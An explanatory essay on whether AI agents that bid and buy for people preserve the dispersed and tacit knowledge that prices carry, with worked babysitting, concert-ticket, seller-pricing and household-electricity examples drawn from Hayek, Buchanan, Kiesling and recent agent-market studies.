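# Whether AI agents that infer our preferences preserve the tacit knowledge in prices

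## What knowledge prices are said to carry

According to the knowledge argument for markets, prices combine what many separate people know. A person who buys, refuses to buy or holds out for a better offer moves the price a little, and strangers then adjust to the new price without learning why it changed. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, gave the argument its classic form in 1945. Later writers in his tradition, the Austrian School, extended it to tacit knowledge, which people use in acting but cannot fully put into words.

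The argument assumes that the person with the knowledge does the buying, which may not be true with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that searches, bids, bargains or buys for a person, its principal, based on an estimate of what the principal wants. If the estimate is good, the price may move just as it would have if the principal had bought in person, but anything the estimate leaves out never reaches the price, and nobody could tell from the price that it was missing. How much is lost depends on which knowledge prices carried to begin with, and Hayek and his successors had several kinds in mind.

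### The tin example

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) begins by objecting that economists assume someone has all the facts about resources, preferences and available means, so that finding the best use of the resources is a matter of logic. In a real society, each person has only a few of those facts, often incomplete and at odds with what others believe. Hayek cared most about local knowledge, meaning knowledge of one's own circumstances at a particular time and place, whether or not anyone could state it. His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who deals in short-lived opportunities, and someone who knows of an idle machine.

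In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, and tin becomes more expensive. The people who use it need to know only that some of the tin they used to consume can now be used more profitably elsewhere, so they should use less. They don't need to know where the new demand arose, or even whether demand rose or supply fell, and Hayek thinks it very significant that the cause doesn't matter. The few people who know of the change directly shift some tin in response, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, the substitutes for those, and everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

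A price reflects the effect of people's knowledge but not the knowledge itself. A canner who sees the price of tin rise learns how much scarcer tin has become relative to the alternatives, but not that a mine has flooded. Hayek compares such a producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, published in Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that prices cannot reflect everything about people's preferences and circumstances because they reflect only decisions about whether to buy or sell.

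This requires less of agents than one might expect. An agent doesn't need all of its principal's tacit knowledge, because the price never contained all of it either. It has to make the same offers and refusals the principal would have made and, which is harder, keep doing so as things change. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change, and he conceded that prices work less well as they become more rigid. An agent would bring back some of that rigidity if its estimate of the principal's preferences was once right but nobody has corrected it since.

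### Facts, know-how and wants

Most of the knowledge Hayek describes in the 1945 essay can be put into words. The shipper, for example, could type "half a hold free, leaving Rotterdam on Tuesday" into a form. Hayek did not use the word "tacit" in the essay. According to *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (2010), he wrote about skills and techniques of thought in the 1930s and adopted the term itself in the 1960s, using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's concept without accepting all its implications. Later writers often treat all dispersed knowledge as tacit. This mistake matters for agents because people can give them facts that can be stated.

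Kiesling (2018), in *Toward a Market Epistemology of the Platform Economy*, distinguishes knowledge that is private and diffuse, knowledge that depends on context, and knowledge that may not exist outside the economic process. A similar division, based on what an AI agent could receive before a choice is made, separates private facts, know-how that people show only by choosing, and wants that form as they choose.

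Private facts, such as a spending limit, an allergy, the date of a wedding or the stock in a warehouse, are the easy case because people can tell an agent about them in advance. The practical obstacles are that people leave out facts they do not realize are relevant and do not always report changes.

Know-how is harder to put into words. Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell", and his *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the standard illustration: a man can say that he knows how to ride a bicycle, but he cannot say how he keeps his balance. The economist Don Lavoie applied the idea to markets in "The Market as a Procedure for Discovery and Conveyance of Inarticulate Knowledge" (1986), a passage of which is quoted in a blog post by DBx (2022), *Bonus Quotation of the Day*. Lavoie argues there that a modern economy has a virtually infinite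 number of technically workable ways to make any given thing, but very few of them are economical. Prices narrow the possibilities to a handful that look profitable. Producers try those, and only some turn out to be profitable.

Hayek described the human side of this process in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He spoke of skills that people have but could not describe in detail or report to a government agency. Much of this knowledge is an ability to detect certain conditions, and people can use it well only once they learn from the market what others want and how urgently.

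A restaurant cook who looks over a crate of fish at the harbour and walks away may be unable to say what put her off, yet her refusal pushes the price down slightly. Caldwell (2005), in *Information, the Tip of the Tacit Iceberg*, states that no mechanism can elicit such knowledge, but that prices still end up reflecting it. The two claims are compatible because the cook can affect the price by refusing to buy, without explaining why.

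Asking questions is therefore a poor way for an agent to get at know-how, but watching may be quite a good one. A record of every crate the cook took or left contains the evidence that reached the price, and more detail. Knowledge Jump quotes another of Polanyi's examples, that we can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot tell how. Software now recognises faces by learning from examples, without anyone writing down the rule, and cases like this lend some support to the claim that AI makes tacit knowledge transferable. But the cook's record helps only with crates that resemble the earlier ones, and only if the agent has access to whatever the cook was responding to. A log of prices and weights would not be enough if the cook was responding to the smell.

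A different difficulty arises if people form their wants while choosing. Textbook models assume that each person has a utility function, a complete ranking of everything they might have, and that the market finds the best trades given those rankings. Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a short note from 1982, denied that people bring such a function to market. In his account, the function comes from their choices, and an economist can only write it down afterwards, as something they acted "as if" they were maximising. He concluded that even an omniscient designer could not reproduce the outcome of their trading, because participants do not know what they will choose until they enter the process.

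Kiesling gives an everyday example. Someone asked out of the blue what she would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water will probably have no idea. She will have an answer if she is in an airport with a free drinking fountain and a can at $1.99, or at a café after a five-mile walk on an 80-degree day with a can at $1.49. Hayek applied the same idea to whole markets in his lecture. He argued that we find out through competition which things count as goods and how scarce or valuable they are. If we already knew those facts, competition would be as absurd as a race whose winner we knew in advance.

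An agent cannot be told of a want of this sort in advance, because the want does not exist yet. It can still guess, and may guess well. Buchanan's argument is a logical one that depends, as he says, on freedom of the will. It rules out certain knowledge of a choice before the choice is made, but it allows confident predictions, such as that most people who have walked five miles in the heat will pay $1.49 for a cold drink. But even an accurate prediction does not teach the buyer what she would learn by weighing the price, paying and drinking. She would come away knowing a little more about what she likes, and would use that knowledge in her next choice.

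In practice, hidden know-how is hard to distinguish from newly formed wants. AdamSmithWorks' *Extras* (2023), a discussion of Lavoie's work, describes a shopper who sets out to buy one thing but buys another when she has to part with the money. She may have preferred the second item all along without being able to say so, or the preference may have formed at the shelf. The receipt is the same either way, but with enough receipts an agent could infer only a settled preference, not one that has yet to form.

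Lavoie wrote, in a passage that AdamSmithWorks quotes, that in the relevant sense "the data do not exist". This sounds like the harsher possibility, but his next sentences are about a planning agency that would have to extract knowledge from millions of minds, a much larger job than an agent with one principal faces.

### What an agent has to go on

Preference inference means using instructions, interviews, past behaviour or general patterns to estimate what a principal wants. Each of these inputs suits some kinds of knowledge better than others.

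Instruction is what the principal tells the agent, such as "find a sitter for Saturday for no more than $60". It conveys private facts well if the principal thinks to mention them. In an interview, the agent asks questions, so it can learn facts the principal would not have mentioned and ask about trade-offs ("would you pay $10 more for someone you already know?"). But the principal answers without facing the choice, a weakness shown by the sparkling-water example. Past behaviour covers purchases, refusals and times when the principal overrode the agent. The agent learns know-how mainly from this behaviour, but all of it comes from earlier circumstances.

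The fourth input is the model prior, which is what a model assumes about a person before it has any information specific to them. The prior comes from patterns across many people, so Hayek's criticism of government statistics applies closely to it. Statisticians, he argued, have to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may be just what matters for a given decision. A prior lumps people together in the same way. It is also the only input that is always present. When the instruction doesn't cover a subject, the interview skipped it and the record contains little about it, the prior fills the gap, and the resulting offer looks no different from one based on better evidence.

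None of the four is the moment of choice itself, and the nearest substitute comes when the principal sees the result. In a later post at Knowledge Problem, Kiesling argues that delegation relocates the knowledge problem without solving it. She observes that people often discover their preferences from outcomes, and that some knowledge surfaces only when a principal looks at what the agent did and objects that she meant something else. By then the trade has gone through, so the principal's objection can only improve the next offer.

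### Three tests on a Saturday night

Five families want a babysitter on Saturday, and three sitters are free. The families' willingness to pay, meaning the most each would pay for the evening, is $90, $70, $60, $45 and $30. An app assigns the sitters to the three families with the highest offers and charges each the same price, halfway between the lowest winning offer and the highest losing one. If every family offers its full willingness to pay, the price is $52.50, halfway between $60 and $45.

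On Friday night the grandmother of the $45 family goes into hospital, and a sitter is now worth $100 to them. If they raise their offer in the app themselves, the families offering $100, $90 and $70 get sitters, and the rate rises to $65. The $60 family stays at home. They don't need to know about the hospital, just as the users of tin don't need to know why tin has become scarce. A student who would not give up her evening for $52.50 may also decide that $65 is worth it.

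When agents make the offers, they pass the responsiveness test if a change in people's circumstances moves the price as it would have if those people had acted themselves. An agent that still has $45 on file leaves the rate at $52.50 and fails. The knowledge it lacks is a plain private fact that one message would have supplied. People who do their own buying get such facts into the price just by buying, but with an agent in between, someone has to remember to send the message, and a parent on the way to the hospital may forget.

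The allocation test asks whether goods go to the people who value them most. With the stale estimate, the sitters go to the families at $90, $70 and $60, for a total value of $220. The best available total was $260. (Value here means willingness to pay, which depends on how much money people have. A rich family's evening at the cinema can outbid a poor family's emergency under this test, with or without agents.)

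A market can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a model detects signs of a medical emergency in the neighbourhood but attributes them to the wrong household, so that the $30 family's agent offers $100 while the $45 family's agent does not change its offer. The rate goes to $65, which is correct, so anyone judging the agents by price alone would find no fault. But the sitter goes to a family that did not greatly need her, and the total value falls to $190, which is worse than if no agent had noticed anything.

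The discovery test is whether individuals and market participants still learn of wants and opportunities that nobody knew about beforehand. Suppose the $70 family's agent correctly books a sitter every week at any rate up to $70. If the parents had seen the $65 rate themselves, they might have hesitated, stayed in for once, and found they liked it better. Because the agent's estimate was right, no occasion to revise it came up. Discoveries also happen in the market, as when a sitter tries offering early Sunday mornings and finds that parents will pay more to sleep in than to go to the cinema.

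Caldwell distinguishes search from discovery. In a search, people know roughly what is missing and can weigh the effort of looking against the likely gain. Discovery, as the Austrian economist Israel Kirzner described it, removes an ignorance people did not know they had, so it comes as a surprise. Agents plainly make search easier, but it does not follow that they leave room for discovery.

It is also much harder to measure. Hayek pointed out that an observer can check how well competition discovers facts only in artificial situations where the observer already knows them, and that the result would then be of little interest. Trials of agents have the same problem. Researchers who assign each participant a value for the good can measure responsiveness and allocation to the dollar, but because the values are assigned, no participant can find out what she wants.

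### Do agents with fixed objectives discover anything?

The starkest case against agents is Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, a 2026 article from the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics. In its example, a buyer's agent has a function that encodes budget, quality and delivery, and a seller's agent has one that encodes margins and capacity. The article argues that when the two settle on a price that satisfies both functions, they reveal nothing that was not already implicit in what their owners assigned. A human buyer who pays $12 to avoid walking to a competitor, by contrast, reveals something about herself that no algorithm could have extracted beforehand. The article concludes that an economy of such agents is closer to central planning than to a market, because owners set the agents' objectives much as planners set production targets,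 and it calls for human approval of consequential trades.

This is weak as a claim about private facts. The $65 rate for babysitters follows from all five families' limits together, given three sitters and the app's rule, but no family knows all five. Hayek answered the same argument in the last part of his 1945 essay, where he criticized the economist Joseph Schumpeter for saying that consumers who value goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that implication holds only between propositions present to one and the same mind. The rate is therefore "already implicit in the objective functions" only for an onlooker who can read every function, and nobody in the market can. Mises Wire relies on the essay that contains this rebuttal for its own account of prices.

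The article also confuses fixed limits with known ones. It likens bargaining between agents to a game of complete information, in which each player knows what every outcome is worth to the others. Two agents that keep their limits private are not playing that game, even if the limits are rigid. The two-party example also makes the claim look stronger than it is. An outsider who sees a deal between one buyer and one seller learns only that the buyer's maximum was at or above the price and the seller's minimum was at or below it. Where the price fell between these limits may depend on haggling. With more bidders, the range between these limits narrows, and the price reflects more of what the others would have offered.

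The likeness to central planning does not hold up well either. A planning board would need all the knowledge in one place. Agents with separate principals leave it scattered, and each commits its own principal's money. Lavoie, in a passage quoted by Econlib, traced the information in prices to the tug of many competing bidders, each staking his own wealth "or that which it is his responsibility to manage". He did not require the bidder to be the owner. He went further and considered supercomputers that surpass human minds in every respect, and he expected even their intellect to do more good in competition than under a single plan. (That does assume a number of minds that are really separate.)

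The article's evidence comes from digital advertising, where software has long acted for both buyers and sellers. It cites an estimate of $41.4 billion in global losses from fraud and puts the share of spending lost to fraud at 20 to 30 percent. The mechanism is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Sellers produce fake clicks because the buying software pays for clicks. This is a serious warning for any agent that ranks offers by a score, but it has little bearing on whether honest objectives reveal anything. By the article's own numbers, 70 to 80 percent of spending is not lost to fraud, which is hard to reconcile with its description of a market "not allocating advertising to human minds at all".

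The claim is stronger for know-how, though how much stronger depends on where the agent's objective came from. If the cook at the harbour filled in a form with fields for price, species and delivery time, her ability to spot a bad crate is lost, as the Mises Wire article predicts, but some of it survives if the agent fitted its estimate to hundreds of her refusals. Updating also matters. The article describes agents as running on "fixed or slowly-updated" objectives, but those two differ widely. This criticism applies much less to an agent that revises its estimate after every refused crate than to one that its owner set up a year ago.

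The claim is strongest for wants that form as people choose. If Buchanan was right, the function an agent has on Friday stands in for choices the principal has not made and, having delegated them, will not make. It is not a copy of anything in her head. The woman with the $12 purchase learns what ten minutes are worth to her today by deciding whether to go to the competitor ten minutes away. An agent with a figure for her time might buy at the same $12, and the trade would pass both the responsiveness and the allocation tests, but she would not learn what those ten minutes were worth to her.

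Even here, "nothing is discovered" goes too far, because the customer still sees what arrives and can send it back. People also bought by habit and standing order long before there were agents, so it is fairer to compare agents with those practices than with a shopper who deliberates over every can of water. The article also offers very little argument for its claim that agents are structurally incapable of Kirzner's "entrepreneurial alertness", the ability to notice profit opportunities that nobody has yet recognised. An agent's objective determines what counts as a good result, but it does not list in advance every opportunity the agent might come across while pursuing it.

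The article's best example is a new product. Neither the entrepreneur who launches it nor the consumer knows what it is worth. It does not appear in the consumer's instructions, interviews or purchase records, so an agent can bid on it only by treating it as a variety of an older product.

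## How a guessed preference becomes a price: a worked market

Markets can work well even when the traders in them have no skill. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that named prices at random, and the market still achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. This result may not carry over to AI agents, because each program was given the exact value of the good to its trader, which an agent has to guess.

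### What the random traders knew

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon after the 1987 stock market crash. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) says his students had written trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code. A buyer's program picked a random number between zero and the buyer's value, and a seller's program picked one between the seller's cost and $200. The programs had no memory and were not written to learn or maximise profit. They did about as well as human traders, so Gode and Sunder spent months looking for bugs and found many, but none that changed the result.

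Ladley (2012) describes the published design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve traders met in a continuous double auction, where buyers can raise their bids and sellers can lower their offers at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an offer. Gode and Sunder ran this market with business students, with the random programs, and with a version of the programs that could trade at a loss. They measured efficiency, which is the traders' total gains from trade as a share of the maximum possible. The students and the loss-avoiding programs both reached about 99 percent, while the programs that could trade at a loss reached roughly 90 percent and their prices did not converge.

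Gode and Sunder credited the result to the market's rules, among which they counted the no-loss limit as a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the limit is not a budget constraint. A budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has, whereas the limit in the simulations stopped her from bidding more than the good was worth to her, which no auctioneer knows. To enforce such a rule, they point out, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. They also deny that prices converged in any useful sense. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people.

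They seem to be right about the limit, which contains all the private knowledge in the experiment. The random programs knew only that limit, which is the fact that matters most here, but knowing it may not be enough under other rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that avoiding losses does not guarantee an efficient outcome once traders can no longer keep drawing fresh random prices.

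Recent experiments with language models also supply the values. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the prompt gives each buyer the item's value to it and treats any higher bid as invalid. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers exact price limits between $0.75 and $3.25, so the market should have settled at $2.00 with six trades a round. It did not fully settle with any of the three models tested. Agents running on GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, averaged two to four trades a round, partly because they kept improving their offers by one cent at a time. Their efficiency was between 36 and 67 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, with efficiency rising from 79 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the fifth.

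So an agent can know its principal's value perfectly and still fail to make the deal. In later work that Ladley recounts, Gode and Sunder listed this as one of three ways markets lose gains from trade. In the other two, traders accept deals that lose them money, and people who value a good less displace people who value it more. A wrong estimate of value can cause both, however well the agent bargains. To isolate the effect of wrong estimates, we can assume that agents bid exactly what they believe the good is worth to their principals, and that every deal that should go through does.

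### When mistakes reach the price

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, describes two distortions that follow when an agent's choices differ from what its principal wants. At given prices, the agent may buy a worse bundle of goods, as if the principal had made a mistake. The mistakes of many agents may also move prices, so that they no longer reflect how much people want each good relative to others.

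They argue that prices won't be distorted if markets are large enough that each consumer has little effect on the price, and if the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. The babysitting market shows why size matters. One stale estimate distorted the rate among five families, but it would make no visible difference among fifty thousand. If other agents in that larger market erred at random in both directions, their mistakes might cancel.

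Mistakes that many agents make in the same direction do not cancel, however large the market is. In Hadfield and Koh's examples, agents could share an error because they favour certain marketplaces or because a third party manipulates them. Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of one agent may make correlated mistakes, and mention the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

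Even if both conditions hold, they protect only the price. The principals still get worse bundles.

### Seats for a fifth of the buyers

This example is this reference's own, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A very large number of people each want one seat at a concert, and there are seats for a fifth of them. The values they place on a seat follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. If they all bid their own values, the price settles at $116.80, which exactly a fifth of them are willing to pay. The people who get seats value them at $128.00 on average.

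Now agents do the bidding. Each agent has a signal of its principal's value, which it might get from an interview or from past purchases. The signal equals the true value plus random noise, which is independent across agents, averages zero and has a standard deviation of $20. Each agent combines the signal with its model prior:

bid = m + w(signal − m)

Here m is the prior mean, the amount the agent would bid for a stranger, and w is the weight on the person, the share of the estimate that comes from evidence about the principal. With m = $100 and w = 0.5, a signal of $140 leads to a bid of $120. Bidding below the signal is sensible here because an unusually high signal is probably due in part to noise. The best weight is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. Both variances are 400 here (20 squared), so the best weight is 0.5.

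| Who bids, and how | Price | Average value to those who get seats | Average gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bid their own values | $116.80 | $128.00 | $11.20 |
| Agents, w = 0.5, m = $100 | $111.90 | $119.80 | $7.90 |
| Agents, w = 0.5, m = $110 | $116.90 | $119.80 | $2.90 |
| Agents bid the raw signal (w = 1) | $123.80 | $119.80 | −$4.00 |

With a correct prior mean of $100, the price comes out about $5 too low. The agents pull every estimate halfway toward the mean, so the bids have a standard deviation of $14.10 instead of $20, and the top fifth of bids starts at a lower figure. With a prior mean of $110, every bid is $5 higher, which almost exactly offsets the effect of the narrower spread. The resulting match with the true price is a coincidence, but an economist who compared the two prices would conclude that these agents represent people very well. Buyers pay $5 more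 than they would with the correct prior, for the same seats.

The agents do equally badly on the allocation test in all three cases. The bids are always in the same order as the signals, so the same people get seats whatever the prior mean is and whatever positive weight the agents put on the person. Only about 57 percent of the seats go to people who would have won one with their own bids. Only better evidence about each person would improve the allocation. If the standard deviation of the noise were $10, the best weight would be 0.8, the price would be $115.10 and the average value to those who get seats would be $125.00. Studies of models of individuals have begun to measure how noisy such signals are in practice.

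Of the approaches in the table, bidding the raw signal gives buyers the worst result, even though it seems the most faithful because the agent adds no assumptions of its own. The winners are disproportionately people whose agents overestimated how much they value the seat, and on average they pay $4 more than it is worth to them. This effect is closely related to what auction theorists call the winner's curse.

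To test responsiveness, suppose the band announces that this is its last tour, and a seat becomes worth $10 more to everyone. If people bid for themselves, the price rises by $10. The agents' signals also rise by $10, but half of each bid comes from the prior, so if the prior doesn't reflect the news, the price rises by only $5. At m = $110, where the two prices had nearly matched, the agents' price rises to $121.90 and the true price to $126.80.

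### Errors that cancel in values but not in demand

This may look like a counterexample to Hadfield and Koh. The market is large, the agents' errors are independent, and the bids are right on average with either raw signals or a prior mean of $100. Yet the price is $7 too high with raw signals and about $5 too low with that prior.

A price depends on how many people want to buy at that price, not on the average of what they think the good is worth. Since each person buys one seat or none, an error in the estimate has an effect only if it moves the bid from below the price to above it, or the reverse.

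When agents act on the raw signals, about 27.6 percent of them want a seat at the true price of $116.80. There are seats for only 20 percent, so the price has to rise. Too many agents want seats because the true price lies on the downward slope of the bell curve, where more people have values just below the price than just above it. Noise therefore pushes more people's signals above the price than below it.

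The cautious agents with m = $100 err the other way. They bid too little for the keenest fans and too much for the least keen, and these errors average zero across the crowd. But the underbids occur around the price, where they can prevent a purchase, and most of the overbids are for people who would not have bought anyway. Only 11.7 percent of these agents would buy a seat at $116.80.

Even the direction of the error depends on how scarce seats are. If there were seats for half the crowd, the price would be $100 with or without noise. If there were seats for four fifths, raw signals would make the price too low, at $76.20 instead of $83.20.

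For this kind of good, errors cancel at every price only if the agents' bids have the same distribution as people's values, which is a much stronger requirement than being right on average. The requirement is weaker for goods that people buy in variable amounts. For example, if everyone bought a quantity equal to some personal number minus the price, random errors in those numbers would cancel in total demand.

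Hadfield and Koh's condition is sound if "mistakes" means buying too much or too little, which is the natural reading because they are discussing consumption. It does not imply that agents with unbiased value estimates leave prices unchanged. Hadfield and Koh come close to this point in a footnote to an earlier version of the chapter, where they refer readers to research on how random choice affects demand because agents may observe preferences only with noise.

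One could tune the agents to get the price right. With m = $100 and a weight of about 0.71, the bids have a standard deviation of $20 and the price is $116.80. But each agent's typical error about its own principal would grow from $14.10 to $15.30, so an agent that serves only its principal has no reason to adopt that weight. In a sense the price of $111.90 is also correct, since it accurately reflects what the agents know, which is less than what the people know.

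### When agents learn from agents' bids

So far the prior has stayed fixed. In practice a developer would update it as data came in, and the most plentiful data might be the bids that agents had already made. Suppose the crowd comes back for a concert every month and the agents get fresh signals each time. After each concert, the developer sets the prior's mean and standard deviation to those of that concert's bids and recalculates the best weight. The agents start with the mistaken prior mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $20.

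| Round | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Weight on the person | Price | Effect on the price if everyone's value rises by $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.00 | $20.00 | 0.50 | $116.90 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $105.00 | $14.10 | 0.33 | $111.30 | $3.30 |
| 3 | $103.30 | $9.40 | 0.18 | $107.10 | $1.80 |
| 4 | $102.70 | $5.10 | 0.06 | $104.00 | $0.60 |
| 5 | $102.60 | $1.80 | 0.01 | $102.70 | $0.10 |

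The bids in the first round average $105, so the refit removes half of the error in the mean. But the agents pulled those bids toward the prior, so the bids vary less than people's values do, and the refit underestimates how much people differ. The agents then put less weight on each person's signals, which makes the next round of bids even more alike. By the fifth round, the agents give almost no weight to the signals that could correct the prior, so its mean stalls near $102.50 and the remaining error is permanent.

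The buyers would have little reason to complain. The bids still follow the order of the signals, so seats are matched to buyers as well as before, and the people who get seats now gain about $17 each on average. The concert promoter is worse off. A second night that would be worth staging at $116.80 may not be worth staging at $102.70, and the promoter can no longer judge the demand for it from the price. If bids have to be in whole dollars, the ranking also disappears by the sixth round, when every agent bids $103. Seats are then assigned by lottery, to people who value them at $100 on average.

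A developer who understood the problem could fix it. The variation in people's values equals the variation in the agents' best estimates plus the remaining uncertainty about each person, which the refit leaves out. If the developer adds that uncertainty back, the weight stays at 0.5 and the error in the mean halves every round. But this requires knowing how noisy the signals are, which can't be determined from the bids alone. A developer could also easily miss the problem, because a log of offers from agents looks much like a log of offers from people.

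Refitting on people's own choices avoids the problem. If people buy for themselves for a while at a range of prices, their purchases and refusals trace out the true distribution, and a single refit restores a prior mean of $100, a standard deviation of $20 and a weight of 0.5. The price goes back to $111.90. (It does not go to $116.80, because the agents' signals are as noisy as before.)

A small amount of this data helps less than one might expect. If a tenth of the records come from people's own choices and the rest from agents' bids, the mean error disappears over time, but the weight on the person settles at only about 0.11. The price is then about $102.60, and a $10 rise in everyone's value raises it by about $1.10. If half of the records come from people, the weight settles at about 0.40 and the price at $109.40. People's own choices also matter for the discovery test, because agents'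 bids leave out wants that people form while choosing.

### How sellers respond to agents' errors

In the concert example, nobody sets the price and the number of seats is fixed. Many sellers, however, set their own prices and will take into account how agents choose. As a result, an agent's error can benefit consumers, and better choices can lead to higher prices.

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) studies the case in which distorted choices help. It is about targeted persuasion, but Hadfield and Koh apply the result to agents whose choices depart from their principals' preferences. A single seller faces buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price p, it sells to a share 1 − p of them, so its revenue is p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 1/2. Consumers' total gain is then 1/8.

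Suppose someone who wants to help consumers can raise particular people's willingness to pay, at a cost. Dai and Koh prove that the best plan is to pick a target price, raise the people just below it to exactly that price, and leave everyone else alone. The additional sales make the target price as profitable for the seller as the old one. In their example, the price falls from 1/2 to about 0.27. To earn the same 1/4 at that price, the seller has to sell to about 93 percent of people, but only 73 percent would have bought without the manipulation. The other 20 percent pay more than the good is worth to them. Everyone who would have bought at 1/2 saves nearly half the price, though, and consumers as a group gain roughly twice as much as they did originally, before subtracting the cost of the manipulation.

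The result is real, but it gives little reassurance about ordinary errors. It depends on deliberate distortions, designed by someone who knows each person's value and wants to help consumers. When the seller controls the same technology, the price rises to about 0.82. Noise in agents' estimates also wouldn't affect only the people just below a target price.

*How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) derives a smaller price reduction from the opposite approach, in which a platform keeps a tenth of consumers away from the seller, choosing people who would have paid well above the usual price. At prices below that group's values, revenue becomes p(0.9 − p), and the best price falls from 1/2 to 9/20. An agent that wrongly turned down purchases for just those people would have the same effect, so other buyers would pay less while the people it acts for would go without.

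Two models from November 2026 deal directly with AI buyers. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), two sellers offer subscriptions with complicated fees. Each chooses a markup of 0, 4 or 8 a month and one of three ways to describe the same fees. The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small language model that is told what each service is worth to it, so its mistakes come from misreading prices rather than misjudging wants.

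Ning compares two ways of helping a model choose between offers. In the first, called the calculator, the model writes formulas for the two total costs, and ordinary software evaluates them and picks the better deal. In the second, called disclosure, the model sees the correct totals but makes the choice itself. Over a fixed set of offers, the best option is picked 84.00 percent of the time with the calculator and 68.57 percent with disclosure. Consumers also do better with the calculator.

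The ranking reverses when the sellers tailor their offers to the buyer. Ning looks for the worst outcome for consumers in which neither seller could profit by changing its offer alone. In that outcome, consumer surplus is 32.92 with the calculator and 53.06 with disclosure, in the simulation's own units. Both sellers charge a markup of 4 with the calculator and none with disclosure. The calculator makes fewer errors, but they occur where a seller can profit from them. In one case the model left out some of the fees and computed totals of 129 and 162 when the true ones were 166.8 and 288, so it chose a deal worth 60 to the buyer over one worth 121.2. When its rival charges a markup of 4 and uses the medium-complexity description, a seller that drops its own markup to zero loses profit with the calculator but gains with disclosure.

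The size of this reversal is uncertain, and its direction may be too. When Ning resampled the 48 scenarios and solved the game again each time, the middle 95 percent of results ran from 13 units in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of disclosure. The sellers' strategies are also calculations, since no seller in the study learned or adjusted anything. But whatever the exact figures, an agent's error rate on a fixed menu does not measure how much its errors are worth to a seller who can change the menu. The same should be true of errors about what people want.

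Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, assume that the AI knows exactly how much each consumer is willing to pay for quality, so it has no preferences to infer. Consumers who choose for themselves compare two products and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more. The AI either recommends the best two products and leaves the choice to the consumer, or picks one product for the consumer to approve.

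A recommendation can harm consumers even when the AI ranks the products correctly. Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. Some consumers who used to buy the best product now see it next to a mid-range one, notice the price difference and switch. Compared with their old purchase, they lose more in quality than they save in money. This can happen even though the best product is still on the list and has become cheaper.

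If the AI picks the product itself, this mistake disappears, but prices may rise. In one example, three products have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and a platform sells the better two. Consumers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and they give half weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out less. Without AI, price stands out more, so consumers give the difference in quality only half weight and the two sellers compete hard on price. The formulas in Guo and colleagues give prices of about 0.065 and 0.029. With an agent that gives quality its full weight and can also buy the third product from outside the platform, prices rise to about 0.126 and 0.052. Consumers as a group are worse off, even though each agent acts on its consumer's exact preferences.

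In this case the agent's prices reflect people's preferences more accurately than the old prices did. The old prices were lower because they also reflected people's mistakes, which happened to benefit the people who made them.

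## Household devices that bid for electricity

In a transactive energy system, thermostats, car chargers and batteries bid for electricity in a local market on their owners' behalf. The market sets a new price every few minutes. Devices that bid above it run, and the rest wait. Utilities are interested because much of the grid's capacity is used for only a few hundred hours a year, and shifting some demand away from those hours is cheaper than building more lines.

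A thermostat has to infer unusually little. It can measure how cold the room is, and its owner sets the target temperature. It still has to infer how much money a degree of warmth is worth to the owner, which few people could say.

### One five-minute cycle

In 2006 and 2007, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested household devices that bid for electricity on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) give the full bidding rule in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*.

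For each part of the day, such as the hours when everyone was asleep or out, the owner chose a desired temperature and a comfort setting with a name like "balanced comfort". Each setting stood for two numbers that the owner never saw. One was how far the room could drift from the desired temperature, and the other was a factor, k, that made the bid rise more or less steeply as it drifted. For heating, the rule amounts to this:

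bid = average price + k × σ × (desired temperature − room temperature) / (desired temperature − lowest allowed temperature)

The average price is the mean over the previous 24 hours, and σ is the standard deviation of the price over the same period. The device bids the average price when the room is at the desired temperature, and k standard deviations more when the room is at the owner's limit.

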